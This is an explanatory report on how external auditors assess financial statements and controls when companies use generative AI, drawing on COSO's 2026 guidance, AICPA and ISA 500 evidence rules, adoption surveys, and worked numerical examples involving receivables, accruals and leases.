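# How external auditors evaluate accounting work produced with generative AI

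## How an audit works and where generative AI enters the accounts

In an external audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are right in all material respects. Management prepares the statements, and the auditor gathers evidence about them. In the past few years, companies have begun to use generative AI models for part of the preparation. These models produce text, code or data in response to instructions and may give different answers to the same question. Finance staff use them to match records, work out estimates and draft the text that accompanies the numbers. The auditor's opinion still covers the whole set of statements, however the company produced them.

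### One sale, from invoice to financial statements

Suppose a pump manufacturer has annual revenue of $200 million and pretax profit of $20 million. On December 29 it ships pumps worth $48,000 to a customer who has 60 days to pay. The billing system issues an invoice, and the accounting system makes a two-sided entry of $48,000 in revenue and a $48,000 claim on the customer, called a receivable. The entry goes into a detailed list of customer balances (a subledger) and then, as part of a total, into the general ledger, the company's master record. At year-end the accountants list the balance of every ledger account, make corrections, and group the accounts into the lines of the financial statements. The statements show the $48,000 only as part of two larger figures, $200 million of revenue and, say, $30 million of receivables.

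Each of those figures carries several claims, which auditors call assertions. The revenue figure implies that the sale occurred, that the amount is right and that it belongs to December, not January. The receivables figure implies that the customer owes the money and will probably pay it. Both also imply that nothing is missing, which auditors call completeness. Auditors distinguish between the assertions because a test of one can be useless for another. An auditor who picks recorded invoices and looks for the matching shipping documents can catch a fictitious sale, but not a sale that nobody recorded. To find an unrecorded sale, the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and look for the invoices.

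Small errors usually do not affect the auditor's opinion. Materiality is the size above which an error could reasonably influence someone relying on the statements. Many auditors start from about 5% of pretax profit, which is $1 million for the pump manufacturer, and adjust from there. A much smaller error can still be material if it hides a fraud or turns a loss into a profit. Small errors can also add up, and twenty-one false sales of $48,000 each would exceed $1 million. Auditors therefore test against a lower threshold, called performance materiality, so that small errors together are unlikely to exceed materiality. The PCAOB, the US regulator introduced below, calls this threshold "tolerable misstatement". For the pump manufacturer, it might be $750,000.

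The auditor can test the receivables in two ways. The first is a test of controls, which checks the company's own procedures for preventing or detecting errors in its accounts, known as internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). For instance, the billing system might block any invoice that does not match a customer order and a shipping document. The auditor checks whether that block worked throughout the period, perhaps by picking 25 invoices from across the year and comparing each with its order and shipping document. The second is a substantive procedure, which tests the recorded amount directly. The auditor writes to the customer to confirm the balance, or looks for the customer's payment in February.

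### The audit risk model

How much direct testing the auditor needs depends on how far the controls deserve trust. Auditing textbooks and standards express the trade-off as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on statements that are materially wrong. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's direct tests miss it too. The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but can change only detection risk.

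Suppose an auditor sets a target audit risk of 5% and, to be cautious, assumes an inherent risk of 100%. If testing supports a control risk of 50%, detection risk may be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 10%. If the auditor cannot rely on the controls, control risk rises to 100% and detection risk can be no higher than 5%.

Suppose $750,000 of the $30 million of receivables is false, which is 2.5% of the dollars, and the auditor selects dollars at random and checks the balance each one belongs to. Each pick has a 97.5% chance of landing on a good balance, so the chance that *n* picks all miss the false dollars is 0.975 to the power *n*. That chance drops below 10% at 91 picks and below 5% at 119. An auditor who can't rely on the controls therefore needs 28 more picks on this one account, about 31% more. Real sampling plans also allow for partly wrong balances and for errors the auditor expects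 to find. The auditor could also respond by gathering stronger kinds of evidence or testing closer to year-end.

The percentages are less exact than they look. In practice many auditors grade the risks in words such as "low" or "high", because nobody can measure a 50% control risk. The factors are also not fully separate, since a manager who pushes staff to inflate sales both makes errors more likely and weakens the controls. Auditing standards require some substantive work on every material account, however good the controls look. The direction of the trade-off still holds, so if a company replaces a well-understood control with an AI system that the auditor cannot evaluate, the auditor has to find the missing assurance elsewhere.

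### Who sets the rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards for US public companies. The Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets them for most other US audits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards that many countries adopt, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues the UK's version.

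The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes the framework most US public companies use to judge their own controls. The framework dates from 2013 and has five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies it to generative AI without adding a new framework.

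Every auditor must understand a client's controls, and tests them when planning to rely on them. A separate opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is mainly an American requirement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of public companies to assess ICFR, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on it. Under thresholds in force since 2020, the auditor requirement broadly covers companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares and at least $100 million of revenue, though many newly listed companies are exempt. These thresholds may change. In *Three Trends Shaping Business Strategy in 2026* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the public policy organization of US public company auditors, noted numerous policy proposals that would affect financial reporting and internal controls.

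The two opinions can differ. If the auditor finds a $2 million error and the company corrects it, the statements are right, but the controls still failed to catch the error. An auditor who gives an opinion only on the statements can often ignore a doubtful AI control and test the numbers directly. An auditor who also gives an ICFR opinion can't ignore any control that matters to that conclusion, because the opinion covers the controls themselves.

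### From rules to probable answers

Accounting departments automated much of their routine work long before generative AI, often with robotic process automation, which uses software bots that follow prewritten rules. A bot that matches customer payments to invoices works as long as the invoice number is in the expected field. If the pump customer pays $47,200 with the note "December pumps, less freight", the bot has no rule for it and a person has to match the payment. A generative model can read the note and propose the match. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Oversight in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) likewise notes that older automation typically fails when data arrive in an unexpected format, while generative AI accepts unstructured inputs with much more variation.

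A generative model produces a probable response, so the same question can get different answers on different days. Companies can configure some tools to answer more consistently, but according to the Center for Audit Quality, this reduces the variation without eliminating it. COSO therefore advises companies to treat the output as a set of claims that need validation.

COSO names other properties of generative AI that matter for control. Models, prompts and source data change often, sometimes because a vendor releases an update. Automation spreads small errors as efficiently as good work. Almost any employee can start using the tools, with or without permission. COSO also recommends asking first whether the job needs generative AI, since rule-based automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky.

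### Eight capabilities and three accounting jobs

COSO sorts the uses of generative AI into eight capability types, in rough order from raw data to decision. All eight could touch the pump sale:

| Capability type | What it could do with the pump sale |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Read the customer's order from a PDF |
| Data transformation and integration | Convert the customer's product codes into the manufacturer's own |
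| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match the payment to the invoice |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Run the month-end check of all receivables and open queries on what does not match |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimate how much customers will fail to pay |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scan sales entries for anomalies |
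| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarize the terms of the sales contract |
| Human–AI collaboration | Help an accountant write the code for a sales report |

The fourth type covers AI agents, which are generative systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. COSO gives the example of an agent that pulls ledger and subledger data, runs the reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks and compiles a package for a person to review.

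A reconciliation compares two records that ought to agree. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a shared services center uses generative AI to match the sales that one company in a group recorded with the purchases that its sister company recorded. At month-end, a wrong currency setting turned a number of matches into exceptions, and the books closed two days late. This kind of failure is easy to notice, but a false match is harder to detect because the reconciliation can balance and still be wrong. In another COSO example, the agent posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, and several people must approve any change to the threshold.

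Errors in estimates are harder to notice. At the end of each month, a company must record an accrual for costs it has incurred but not yet been billed for. COSO describes an accounting team that used generative AI to estimate accruals from past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not adjust and recorded no accrual, though the company was still using the service every month. Staff found the error when they compared the month's costs with what they expected. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns and had a controller review the accrual logic at every close.

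The problem concerned the completeness assertion, so checking only the recorded entries would not have found it. COSO gives no amounts, but if the supplier charged $90,000 a quarter, the missing cost would be $30,000 a month, which is trivial for the pump manufacturer. The same omission across 30 such suppliers would total $900,000 a month, above the $750,000 testing threshold.

The third job for generative AI is drafting narrative text. In 2024 the Center for Audit Quality listed drafting financial statement disclosures among the plausible uses, along with summarizing contracts and predicting the right accounting treatment for them. *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, reports that by November 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, and board member Christina Ho were describing companies that draft portions of their financial reports with generative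 tools. COSO gives the example of a quarterly shareholder letter in which the AI assistant's draft included unpublished internal forecasts, an error that would not have changed any total in the ledger.

How much any of these tools matters to the auditor depends partly on whether management relies on the output as evidence for a control or only uses it as a draft that someone checks again. COSO formally makes this distinction.

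### How many companies use it

Early evidence of how companies used AI in their accounting was limited. In the Center for Audit Quality's fall 2023 survey, one in three audit partners said companies in their main industry were using AI in financial reporting or planning to. The *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (PCAOB, 2024), published in July 2024, drew on staff conversations with auditors, mainly at larger firms, and with representatives of several companies. Some companies used generative AI to write first drafts of internal documents, such as summaries of accounting standards, and some used it to help prepare account reconciliations. Companies generally gave its use in finance lower priority than its use in operations and customer service.

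The company representatives questioned whether the output of some tools could be audited, because the tools were black boxes and gave inconsistent results. They also said controls over the training data were hard to establish when an outside vendor had trained the model. Some companies were trying out individual uses to learn what controls they would need before going further. Some audit firms warned that clients' use of the technology could amplify existing IT risks, such as allowing the same person to make and approve entries. The PCAOB staff called their outreach limited and gave no counts, so the report shows which uses existed in 2024 but not how common they were.

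Surveys from 2026 report much higher numbers, but most of them ask about any kind of AI anywhere in the finance function. *Global AI in Finance 2026* (KPMG, 2026) surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March 2026, at companies with revenue of at least $250 million ($500 million in the US). It found that 75% were actively using AI in finance, compared with 30% in 2024, although KPMG changed the scope of the question between the two surveys. For generative AI, 35% were deploying it, 29% were scaling it up, and another 24% were still running pilots.

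There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Technology and financial services companies make up 58% of the sample, every respondent had direct knowledge of AI use in their finance function, and KPMG sells AI services. Oddly, 71% of respondents reported deploying AI agents or going further, but only 64% reported the same for generative AI. Most current agents run on generative models, so some respondents probably classified their tools imprecisely.

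Protiviti's *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 77% of finance groups using AI, many of them in early-stage efforts without a formal plan. Forecasting is the most common use, and Protiviti's August announcement (2026) reported that it rose from 58% to 76% in a year. Forecasts often serve internal planning and never reach the audited statements, so this growth is little evidence of how much AI is used in the accounts themselves. Overall adoption has also grown unevenly. It rose from 37% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, but was only 59% in 2025, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 183 chief financial officers and other senior finance leaders in May and June.

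Surveys that ask narrower questions report much lower adoption. Accounting Seed's *The State of AI in Accounting* (2026), a software vendor's survey of 128 finance and IT staff, found 63% exploring AI tools but only 16% using AI in day-to-day accounting. EY, drawing on roundtables with more than 20 chief financial officers of Fortune 500 companies and on similar earlier discussions, put about 70% still in pilot projects and almost 30% at a moderate level of integration. In its advice to finance leaders for 2026, Gartner said that just 4% of finance teams have moved beyond pilots, which is hard to reconcile with KPMG's 64% unless the two firms define deployment very differently. None of these figures measures the share of audited companies whose published numbers passed through a generative model. It is probably the case that most large companies now use AI somewhere in finance, and that a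 smaller, poorly measured share use it in the accounting records themselves.

In the Center for Audit Quality's spring 2026 survey of hundreds of audit partners at leading firms, 56% reported companies using AI for process automation, and the partners also observed growing use in financial reporting. Asked about AI governance at their largest client, 6% called it advanced, 40% said the structures existed but were incomplete or unevenly applied, and 46% put it at an early stage, according to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means*. A third of the partners named a lack of in-house AI expertise and control capability among the biggest obstacles to AI-related internal control, and 26% named poor documentation of models, assumptions and decision logic.

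Company leaders are more optimistic. In KPMG's survey, 82% agreed that they could produce audit evidence about their AI efficiently and without disruption, and 42% agreed strongly. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but an auditor assessing control risk for an AI-assisted process would have reason to test the leaders' confidence before relying on it.

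## When a company relies on AI output and when it only uses it as a draft

An accountant who approves an AI tool's answers without checking them lets its mistakes into the ledger, while one who checks each answer against the original documents catches a mistake and spends a few minutes correcting it. COSO's working definition of AI reliance covers the first case but not the second, and COSO expects companies to keep more evidence when reliance exists.

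### COSO's definition

A company relies on an AI system's output when management depends on it "as part of the evidence supporting an ICFR control's design or operating effectiveness". A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the error when carried out as planned. The control operates effectively if people or systems actually carry it out that way.

COSO illustrates the definition with two examples of matching journal entries (the entries accountants post to the ledger) with supporting documents. In the reliance example, the AI makes the match and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. In the non-reliance example, the AI suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items, then documents the review and approval.

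Suppose the AI matches the pump manufacturer's $48,000 sale to a shipping document for a different customer, who bought pumps at the same price. A manager who sees only the word "matched" approves the entry, but one who opens the shipping document sees the wrong name. A signature on an entry doesn't show whether the manager opened the document, so an auditor has to find out what the manager looked at to determine whether the company relied on the AI.

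The words "as part of" make the definition fairly broad. A manager who accepts the AI's matches and also compares the month's total with the budget still relies on the AI, because the matches are part of the evidence. But the definition covers only controls, so a company can let AI produce a number without relying on it in this sense. In COSO's example of the missing accrual, the model's estimate was part of the bookkeeping, and the control was the staff's comparison of the month's costs with the costs they expected. That control did not depend on the model, provided the expected costs did not come from it.

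The distinction also affects whether an AI error counts as a control failure. If a person catches a bad match before posting, the control has worked, but if the AI's match was itself the control, the same error is a control failure, even when the amount is trivial. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) advises companies that find a problem in an AI tool to fix it and consider whether they also have a control deficiency.

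Auditors also use "rely" for a decision of their own, which is easy to confuse with management's. The pump manufacturer's management may rely on AI matching while its auditor declines to rely on that control and writes to customers instead. COSO's definition covers only management's reliance.

### The evidence COSO expects

When reliance exists, COSO wants the control to meet the evidence standards that already apply to other controls over financial reporting. It names several items, which the pump manufacturer might keep as follows:

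| Evidence | What the company might keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documented prompt, configuration and model version | The matching instructions, the settings and the model release in use each month | Nobody can tell whether a test in March covers the tool in use in October |
| Clear sampling rationale | The reason for checking 60 matches, and how the accountant picked them | The accountant may have checked only easy items |
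| Exception resolution | The cause of each wrong match, the correction and the search for similar errors | Staff fix one entry while the cause continues |
| Retention of sufficient evidence | The AI's output and the documents behind it | An auditor who arrives in February can't examine a match from the previous March |

The last item matters more for generative AI than for a traditional accounting system. An auditor can often rerun an old report, but the vendor may have withdrawn last year's model, and even the same model may answer differently the second time. A company that kept no record usually can't create one later. This is a good reason for management to agree early with its internal and external auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence, as Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends.

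COSO asks companies to document AI use in proportion to its importance rather than keep everything. The documentation should be enough to show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. When a company doesn't rely on the AI output, COSO says the evidence expectations "may be proportionately lower", but doesn't say by how much. The auditor then mainly needs to see the person's own work, including which items they repeated and which documents they used.

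Companies have an incentive to call their AI output a draft because expectations for drafts are lower. A policy that staff review all AI output is weak support for the label, since a manager can review a match by glancing at a green tick. The auditor has reason to ask for the marked-up documents or to watch the manager do the review.

### How much authority the guidance has

The 2026 document has less authority than the 2013 framework it applies. KPMG notes that COSO's frameworks go through a formal issuance process and warns that the examples in the new guidance don't cover every risk or control. Deloitte advises against treating the guidance as a rulebook.

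COSO lists external auditors among the intended readers of its guidance, but the guidance isn't an auditing standard. A public company that can't say which model version it used in June has not broken a COSO rule, so an auditor who objects has to argue that the remaining evidence doesn't show that the control worked.

COSO calls its definition of reliance a "working definition," adopted to stay consistent with industry discussions that were still under way. KPMG calls AI reliance an emerging topic and notes that COSO focuses on what a reliable state requires without prescribing how a company should reach it. Still, two of the largest audit firms have published advice on applying COSO's document, so many companies will probably be asked for the items on its list.

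### Contract summaries and other drafts

Whether a company relies on AI depends on how it uses the output, not on the kind of task. Any of the uses that the Center for Audit Quality listed in 2024, such as summarizing contracts, could produce either a draft or output the company relies on. If the pump manufacturer's controller reads a sales contract and uses the AI's summary only to find the relevant pages, the summary is a draft. If the controller decides from the summary alone that the sale should be recorded in December, and management counts that decision as a control, the company relies on the AI.

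In one of COSO's cases, a global legal team used generative AI to find clauses in supplier contracts that allowed a party to end the contract at will. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The team began sending low-confidence faxes to people and required reviewers to confirm the extracted clauses before anyone used them to make a legal decision.

A reviewer who compares each clause the AI extracted with the contract can catch clauses that the AI misread or invented, but won't catch clauses it missed without also reading the rest of the contract. A company that checks only the extracted clauses therefore still relies on the AI for the completeness of the list, though not for its accuracy.

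The same gap appears wherever AI selects the items that people review. If an AI tool scans 10,000 sales entries and flags 40, staff may investigate all 40 by hand, but they still rely on the AI to conclude that the other 9,960 are fine.

### When a person repeats only a sample

COSO classifies the control as non-reliance even if the person redoes only a sample of the AI's matches. Suppose the pump manufacturer posts 2,000 journal entries in a month. An accountant picks 60 at random, redoes the matches from the original documents and finds no errors. The other 1,940 entries were posted based on the AI's match alone.

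There is a reasonable argument for COSO's view. The accountant's work on the 60 entries is the evidence that the matching worked, and the AI's output is only what she tested. Auditors also draw conclusions about whole accounts from samples. But her conclusion about the other 1,940 entries is a statistical inference about how the AI performed. If 96 of the 2,000 matches were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. At the average entry size, those 96 entries would total $768,000, just above the company's $750,000 testing threshold.

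The sample is much worse at catching a single large error, because any one entry has a 3% chance of being among the 60, whether it is for $800 or $800,000. The accountant could reduce this problem by repeating every match above, say, $100,000 and sampling the rest. She also can't apply her result to the next month if the vendor updates the model in between, so she needs a record of the model version to know whether it changed.

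It seems more accurate to call checking a sample of the AI's matches partial reliance. Repeating all the matching removes the dependence on the AI's matches, while checking a sample limits it to an extent the accountant can estimate. COSO's list supports this view because it includes a sampling rationale when reliance exists, though the only sampling in the paired examples appears under non-reliance. An auditor would have good reason to request the prompt and version records for a control that uses sampling too.

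Even a person who repeats all the work may still be relying on the AI if they start from data it supplied. In another COSO example, a procurement team used generative AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts, and the tool misread unusual wording in a new template as "no discount". Suppose the affected supplier sold the company $2 million of parts at a 2% discount. An accountant who recalculates every discount from the extracted table will get zero for that supplier and miss the $40,000 error. To avoid relying on the AI, the accountant has to check the terms in the contract itself.

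### When AI writes a formula

Generative AI can also write a formula or program that then does the accounting work without it. Say an accountant asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that calculates how much to set aside for unpaid invoices. The company expects to lose 20% of invoices that are 61 to 90 days late and 50% of those more than 90 days late. The chatbot's formula applies the 20% rate to invoices more than 60 and less than 90 days late, and the 50% rate to those more than 90 days late, so it leaves out invoices exactly 90 days late. If those invoices total $400,000, the company sets aside $80,000 too little.

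This formula always gives the same result for the same data, and COSO's guidance excludes rule-based automation. The auditor can test it like any other spreadsheet, by entering made-up invoices that are 60, 61, 90 and 91 days late and comparing the results with amounts worked out by hand. The 90-day invoice exposes the error. Once the accountant corrects the formula and the auditor retests it, the new test remains useful until someone changes the formula. How the chatbot arrived at its answer doesn't matter much.

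Auditors need to test the AI itself if the company keeps using it to write or run a calculation. If an accountant asks the AI for a new formula every month, testing January's formula does not show that February's is correct. Some spreadsheet programs also have functions that query a generative model whenever a cell recalculates. These look like ordinary formulas, but their results may change even when the data have not.

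A company can also rely on AI output when a person approves the formula. COSO's definition includes evidence about a control's design, so a manager who approves the formula based on the chatbot's report of checking its own work is relying on AI output. The manager can avoid this by running the four test invoices first.

### When nobody knows that AI was involved

COSO uses the term "shadow AI" for unauthorized or ungoverned AI that operates outside formal IT oversight. For example, a clerk who compares customer payments with invoices might, at the end of a busy month, paste both lists into a personal chatbot account, copy the answer into the reconciliation and sign it. The controller would believe that a person had compared the records.

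It makes more sense to treat this case as reliance on AI without the supporting evidence, even though COSO's definition, read literally, might not cover it because management never decided to depend on AI. Management's evidence that the control worked is now a chatbot's answer, and the company has kept neither the prompt nor a record of the model version.

The effect on the audit depends on which opinion the auditor is giving. For an opinion on the financial statements, the auditor can repeat the matches from bank records and invoices, and may find that the clerk's reconciliation is correct. For an opinion on the controls, a correct reconciliation is not enough, because management described a control in which a person compares the documents, and no one compared them. The auditor would also want to know how many other clerks do the same, and for how long.

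An interviewee in Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* saw a risk for both internal and external audits when companies use AI without controls or without anyone knowing. A company can forbid this, but a ban also gives employees a reason to hide their AI use. They will still be tempted to use unapproved tools if the approved ones are slow or poor.

### How auditors find out where AI is used

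Existing rules allow auditors to ask how a company uses AI output. As Ho explains in *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits*, which covers questions and answers the AICPA published in October 2025, auditors must understand a company's IT environment, its risks and its controls. AI that affects the accounts is part of that environment.

The simplest method is to ask. A general question such as "Do you use AI in accounting?" may get a poor answer, because staff don't always know that a feature of their software is AI, and some may not want to say. It is more useful for an auditor to ask the clerk about the work itself, such as who matches the payments, how long it takes, and what happens when the amounts differ. If a reconciliation that took two days last year now takes an hour, the auditor can ask what changed. The finance chief may honestly give a different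 answer from the clerk, so it helps to ask both.

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a transaction from its beginning to the financial statements and has each person show what they do with it. For the pump sale, the auditor would sit beside the billing clerk, see where the invoice data come from and watch someone match the customer's payment. COSO suggests that companies write down "what if" scenarios for each AI capability and use them as evidence in walkthroughs. For example, the pump manufacturer might document what its matching tool does when a payment has no invoice number.

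A walkthrough of an ordinary transaction can miss AI that handles only the unusual ones. If a customer pays a $48,000 invoice in full and quotes the invoice number, an old rule-based bot matches the payment. If the customer pays $47,200 and writes "less freight", the company may send the payment to a generative model. An auditor who follows only the first payment will conclude that the process contains no generative AI. It takes little extra work to follow an unusual payment as well.

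Auditors can also start from the company's own list of AI uses. COSO recommends that companies keep one that records each use's owner, objective, data sources, model and importance. Its sample entry describes a moderately important tool that extracts data from suppliers' PDF invoices using a third-party model in a private cloud. Auditors need somewhat more than this, and Deloitte recommends linking each relevant use to the business processes, assertions and key controls it affects. For the invoice tool, this would show that expenses could be incomplete if the AI skipped an invoice.

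An auditor who picks tools from the list and confirms that they exist will never find a tool that nobody recorded, just as testing recorded sales won't reveal unrecorded ones. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from other sources, such as payments to AI vendors, software contracts or records of the services employees log in to. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys for the same purpose, but a scan of company computers can miss a chatbot on a clerk's own phone, and a survey depends on honest answers.

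Many lists are probably incomplete. Deloitte's *COSO AI framework internal controls for generative AI* cites figures that 25% of organizations report a fully implemented AI governance program and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These figures cover organizations in general, not the finance departments of audited companies, and Deloitte sells help with AI governance. They are broadly consistent with the Center for Audit Quality's spring 2026 survey, in which audit partners gave their largest clients low marks for AI governance.

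Some AI use takes place outside the company. If an outside firm runs the pump manufacturer's payroll and starts using generative AI to classify overtime, nothing changes on the manufacturer's computers. Deloitte advises companies to include these service providers in their oversight of shadow AI. The auditor may learn about the change from a SOC 1 report, in which another auditor examines the provider's controls that affect its customers' accounts.

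A company can also use one product for several accounting tasks and rely on its output at some steps but not others. An invoice tool might read the PDF, convert the product codes and propose the ledger entry. KPMG recommends identifying all of these capabilities and then reviewing the process from end to end, because information can lose its integrity as it passes between steps. If a person checks the proposed entry but nobody checks the converted codes, the record "reviewed by a human" covers only part of the process.

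### The AICPA's 2026 practice aid

In October 2026 the AICPA published a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, with one section on companies' use of AI and another on auditors' own tools. Practice aids help auditors apply the standards but do not have the same authority. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to find out at the start of their work how much the company's financial reporting depends on AI. This question is broader than COSO's because it includes indirect use through other parts of the business. If the pump manufacturer's sales department forecasts demand with AI, and the accountants use that forecast to decide whether unsold pumps have lost value, the AI affects the accounts even though the accountants did not use it themselves.

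The aid also distinguishes AI from ordinary automation, a difference that can change the auditor's risk assessment. The auditor has to find out how the tool produces its answer, because product names are unreliable. Vendors may sell a set of fixed rules as AI or add a generative model to a familiar accounting program.

Bacudo's report names five risks that the aid asks auditors to consider. At the pump manufacturer, they could look like this:

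- **Data risk:** the tool that estimates unpaid invoices never receives the invoices of one subsidiary, so the estimate is too low.
- **Model risk:** a model built on years of steady sales values unsold pumps too highly when demand falls.
- **Hallucination:** a draft accounting memo cites a contract clause that does not exist.
- **Explainability:** nobody can say why the tool treated a $300,000 repair as new equipment, which moves most of the cost into later years.
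- **Bias:** a model that learned mainly from large customers keeps underestimating losses on small ones.

An auditor can look up the missing clause in a minute, but may notice the bias only after comparing several years of predicted losses with actual ones. The aid emphasizes data, and *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) lists accuracy, completeness, diversity, quality, relevance and volume as properties that can influence an AI system's reliability. The aid also tells auditors to consider whether their team has the necessary AI knowledge and data skills or needs a specialist.

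The first edition leaves a substantial gap. It gives auditors little help in judging how likely a client's use of AI is to make the accounts materially wrong, or in weighing the evidence they gather at such a client. The AICPA said it would add more detail on both, but the trade press does not appear to have reported any such addition by early December 2026. Until the AICPA adds it, US auditors have to judge AI-produced information under the general standards for audit evidence.

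## What makes AI-produced information reliable enough to serve as audit evidence

Under the general standards, an auditor needs sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency is the amount of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on relevance (whether the evidence bears on the claim the auditor is testing) and reliability (how far the auditor can trust it). The same requirements apply whether a generative model or a clerk prepared the evidence, such as a table.

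New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) has adopted the IAASB's international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, with small local changes. The XRB's version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), explains that auditors may need less evidence when its quality is higher, but that a larger amount may not make up for poor quality. Generative AI makes this limit more important because it makes supporting material almost effortless to produce. Suppose the pump manufacturer's matching tool writes a paragraph justifying each of 5,000 matches, all based on the same misread list of shipments. Together, the paragraphs provide little more evidence than one of them would, and an auditor would learn more by reading ten of the original shipping documents.

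Under ISA 500, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, if it is in writing, and if it is an original rather than a copy. Information from inside the company is more reliable when the controls over it work. By these criteria, a table that AI extracted from contracts is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from the company and is converted from the originals. Even a scanned contract is less reliable than the paper one, because someone may have scanned it badly or changed it. Extraction adds the risk that the model selects the wrong words or includes some that are not in the contract.

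The auditor can make up for this weakness only if the originals still exist. Some companies throw away paper documents after scanning them, and some electronic files cannot be retrieved after a while. ISA 500 notes that auditors may have to ask a company to keep information for them. If the company uses AI to extract data, it makes sense to ask early in the year, before the company deletes the documents and keeps only the table.

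### The rules for information that a company produces

Auditors use the term "information produced by the entity" for the reports, lists and data they get from the company and use in their tests. ISA 500 requires the auditor to evaluate whether this information is reliable enough for the purpose. Where necessary, that includes getting evidence that it is accurate and complete, and judging whether it is precise and detailed enough. In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* similarly requires the auditor to test the information's accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough.

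Suppose the pump manufacturer uses AI to read its unpaid invoices and list them by the month they were due. The auditor wants to use the list to check the amount set aside for losses, which is again 20% of invoices 61 to 90 days late and 50% of those more than 90 days late. The list may contain every unpaid invoice at the right amount and still not be detailed enough, because invoices due in the same month can fall under different rates. On December 31, an invoice due on October 31 is 61 days late and one due on October 1 is 91 days late. If the list shows $500,000 due in October, the company may need to set aside anything from $100,000 to $250,000.

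These rules apply whether a clerk, a database query or a generative model made the list, but a model's errors can be less consistent. A faulty query usually leaves out the same category every time, such as one subsidiary's invoices, while a model may skip a page in one run and read it correctly in another. An auditor who tests one of the model's lists therefore learns less about the next.

Auditors need more than the company's own statements about the tool. Under ISA 500, inquiry alone ordinarily does not give sufficient evidence that an account is free of material error or that a control works. If the controller says the tool is 99% accurate, the auditor still has to find out who measured that and on which documents. The model's own explanation of its output cannot replace these checks either.

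### When every figure is right but 30 leases are missing

Suppose a retail chain rents 1,200 shops and warehouses. Accounting rules require it to record most leases as a debt equal to the present value of the rent it still has to pay. The chain gives the signed contracts to a generative model and gets back a table with the rent, start date and end date of each lease. Every figure in the table is right, but the table has only 1,170 rows because some of the PDF files contained two leases and the model extracted only the first.

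If the average lease has five years left at $60,000 a year, its present value at 6% interest is about $253,000. Leaving out the 30 leases would therefore understate the chain's debts by about $7.6 million. Profit would hardly change, because the chain still records the rent it pays as a cost. If materiality for the chain is $5 million, this understatement is material.

An auditor who compares rows of the table with the contracts will find no errors, even if she checks all 1,170, because a missing lease has no row. ISA 500 treats this kind of test as not relevant for finding missing debts. For money owed to suppliers, it suggests sources such as later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' own statements.

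To find the missing leases, the auditor has to start from the contracts and look for each one in the table. If she picks 60 of the 1,200 contracts at random, she has a 79% chance of picking at least one of the 30 missing leases. With 113 contracts, the chance is 95%. If every contract has a number, she can use software to compare all 1,200 with the table instead of sampling.

Counting the rows would reveal the missing leases here, but not if the model had also entered 30 other leases twice, because the table would then have the expected 1,200 rows. Once the auditor finds a missing lease, she also needs to know why it is missing. If the cause is that some PDFs contain two leases, she or the company can search for others like them.

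Starting from the contracts works only if the folder of contracts is complete. If a regional office never uploaded 30 of its contracts, the model's table would still match the folder, and the auditor would not see that those leases were missing. The auditor therefore needs a source that the lease team did not compile. Bank records work well because a monthly payment to a landlord with no row in the table suggests a missing lease. They won't reveal a new lease with a rent-free first year, but the chain's list of shop addresses or its insurance policies might.

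### The IAASB's proposed revision of ISA 500

In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500 and changes to two related standards. Comments are due on December 15, 2026. Under its work plan, the IAASB aims to finalize the standards in late 2027.

The new rules would apply to periods beginning about 18 months or more after approval, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a detailed summary by Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB). If the IAASB keeps to its schedule, the rules would probably first apply to calendar-year companies for their 2030 financial year.

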